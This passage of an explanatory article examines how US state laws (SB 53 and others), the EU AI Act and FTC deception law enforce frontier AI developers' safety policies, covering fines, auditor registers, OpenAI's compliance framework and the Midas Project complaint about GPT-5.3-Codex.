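Connecticut has not gone as far as the other three states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says its law focuses on whistleblowers and on companies' internal channels for reporting risks. He also notes that the bills before Congress have not become law. A federal law could override SB 53.

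### California's rules for auditors

Anyone can call himself an AI auditor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on this problem in September 2026.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and systems. Under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency, these organizations will have to show that they have expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

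Before the bill passed, a California State Assembly committee called these organisations "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum. Such a judgement is closer to an outside standard than anything in SB 53. But submitting a model is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to submit one.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A version of the bill published by CalMatters required the register to open by January 2029. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires, and SB 53 does not require any audits.

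California will therefore have a system for checking auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois, which requires audits but has no register of auditors, could make its audits more convincing by having developers choose from a register like California's or by choosing the auditor for them, because a company that pays its auditor can also replace it the next year.

### What a fine would cost

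In all three states, only the attorney general can sue a developer under these acts for failing to follow its safety policy.

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about ten and a half minutes. It takes in $3 million, the maximum for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois, in about 32 minutes. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue, or 17 and a half hours of revenue.

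If keeping a safety promise would delay a model by two weeks and cost the larger developer $100 million in profit, a single fine would hardly affect the decision. The acts don't specify whether each day counts as a separate violation, but a court might treat it as one. Even then, breaking the promise would be cheaper, because 14 violations would cost up to $14 million in California and up to $40 million in New York (one at $1 million and 13 at $3 million).

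The publicity could hurt a developer more than the fine. A customer who ignores a blogger's complaint may pay attention when an attorney general proves in court that a company broke its safety rules. To avoid that publicity, a developer would probably spend far more than $1 million fighting the case.

These acts provide for fines against a developer that breaks its framework, but not for an order to stop training or withdraw a model, so a developer could pay the fine and carry on. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large developers.

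### The European law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't.

The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could cause in the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

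The Act itself requires providers to mitigate risk, so a provider could follow its own policy perfectly and still break the law because the policy was too weak. This is the clearest difference from SB 53. But the Act does not define how much risk is too much, so its standard is much less precise than the numerical benchmarks for American reactors.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains some of the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

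Under that chapter, a company must define tiers of risk for each model, in measurable terms based at least on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The company must then explain why it considers the risk below a given tier acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and later improvements in the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead as planned. It might add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict it, or keep it off the market.

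The company still chooses the acceptable level of risk, as it does under a voluntary policy, but it must defend its choice to the Commission's AI Office, which receives the full framework and a report on each model. A company that accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, would have to explain why in writing. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

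The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

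For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine of that size could change the decision about a two-week delay. The power to have a model withdrawn also brings the EU closer to nuclear regulation than any American state is. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials have to discover the problem and make their case while people are already using the model.

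### Which promises the law can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance framework separate from their better-known voluntary policy. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Code. It also says its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, may go beyond what the law requires, so violating that policy does not necessarily violate SB 53.

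| What a developer publishes | What could break the law |
|---|---|
| Compliance framework | Failing to follow it, or making false statements about following it |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | Failing to publish it, or making false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Voluntary policy | Making false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, or deceiving customers |

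SB 53's ban on false statements applies wherever a developer makes them. California could fine a developer whose voluntary policy describes a security team that does not exist, even if its compliance framework never mentions the team. A broken promise would be harder to punish, because it may have been sincere when made, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

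The two documents define OpenAI's highest level of cyber ability in almost the same way, but their rules for that level differ. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's compliance framework forbids the company to deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level, but it is less explicit about developing such a model further or using it internally. A model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which suggests that riskier models cannot be. The framework also covers internal use only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

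If OpenAI reached this level without adequate safeguards and continued training, it would break its voluntary policy. The promise to stop is the strongest in this area, but also the hardest to enforce by law. To win a case under SB 53, California's attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that permission to continue with acceptable models implied a duty to stop with others, and that the risk from this unreleased model was unacceptable. OpenAI has not defined "acceptable" with a number, and relies on what it calls "a holistic judgment" of the evidence.

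The compliance framework is stricter in other respects. Its threshold for severe harm is similar to SB 53's and far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the European Code requires companies to consider and which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy, where it was called persuasion. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release, so the law has made OpenAI cover the risk again but has not yet produced much of a test for it.

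OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable events would invalidate that reasoning. This is similar to the argument in a safety case. If OpenAI does it well, an official could use the document to ask whether one of those events had already happened.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had taken the precaution of treating as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, and the group argued that OpenAI had begun such use without them.

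OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. The Midas Project had a good point about the text, since a reader of the framework's table would expect the safeguards to apply to every High cyber model. OpenAI may still have been right that the model was not very dangerous, but SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, so a breach would violate the law even if it caused no harm.

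The group could publish its accusation but could not sue. A court would also have had to decide which OpenAI document was its legal framework at the time, and how far a company can rely on its own reading of an unclear rule. If courts accept the company's reading whenever a rule is vague, developers will have a reason to write vague rules.

Enforcement has had little time to develop. By the end of November 2026, California's law had been in force for 11 months, and the Commission had been able to fine AI developers for less than four months. New York and Illinois had not started enforcing theirs.

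### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives its customers, including through a voluntary policy. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

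Suppose a developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the tests. If hospitals chose the product partly because of that claim, the FTC would have a good case. It would have a much weaker case against a company that promised only to "strongly consider" a delay and then decided against it.

A promise about catastrophic risk fits this law poorly. Such a promise mostly protects people who have never used the product, and the developer could argue that no customer bought a subscription because of the company's policy on novel biological weapons. Announcing a weaker policy before acting on it would also make deception harder to prove, at least for customers who joined after the announcement.

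The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. That penalty came seven years after the order, and an AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

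### Whether these laws reward weak policies

A law that requires developers to follow their own safety policies can penalize the company with the more ambitious policy. A developer that promises outside testing of every model breaks the law if it misses one test, while a rival that promises outside testing "where appropriate" can skip it every time and still comply. Both companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less.

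The fines are a weak incentive, since $1 million is too little to make a large developer rewrite its policy. But fines large enough to make companies keep their promises would also make it more expensive to promise something difficult. An outside standard avoids this problem because a company cannot escape the standard by writing a weaker policy.

A developer can limit its legal risk by publishing a modest compliance framework and putting its more ambitious goals in a separate voluntary policy. That is better than dropping the goals, but the public may admire a policy that the attorney general can't enforce. A month after SB 53's duties began, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it cited competition as the reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the cause.

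Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report with lead writer Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check their claims.

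On this view, a weak policy is useful information. If four companies describe strict tests for biological weapons and a fifth describes almost none, legislators can see which practices are feasible and require them of everyone. This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first step, provided that those requirements follow. The argument also depends on frameworks being detailed enough to compare, and the report lists the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make.

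SB 53 is weaker at checking whether developers follow their safety policies than at making them write the policies. California receives summaries, incident reports and tips from employees, but the law does not give it inspectors or require an audit. *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, and that it will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the paper's contributors has since moved to the state office that receives the reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in how developers are checked.

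A legislature could keep these laws flexible and still set minimum requirements. For example, it might let each developer choose most of its methods but require monitoring during every test in which a model can use tools.
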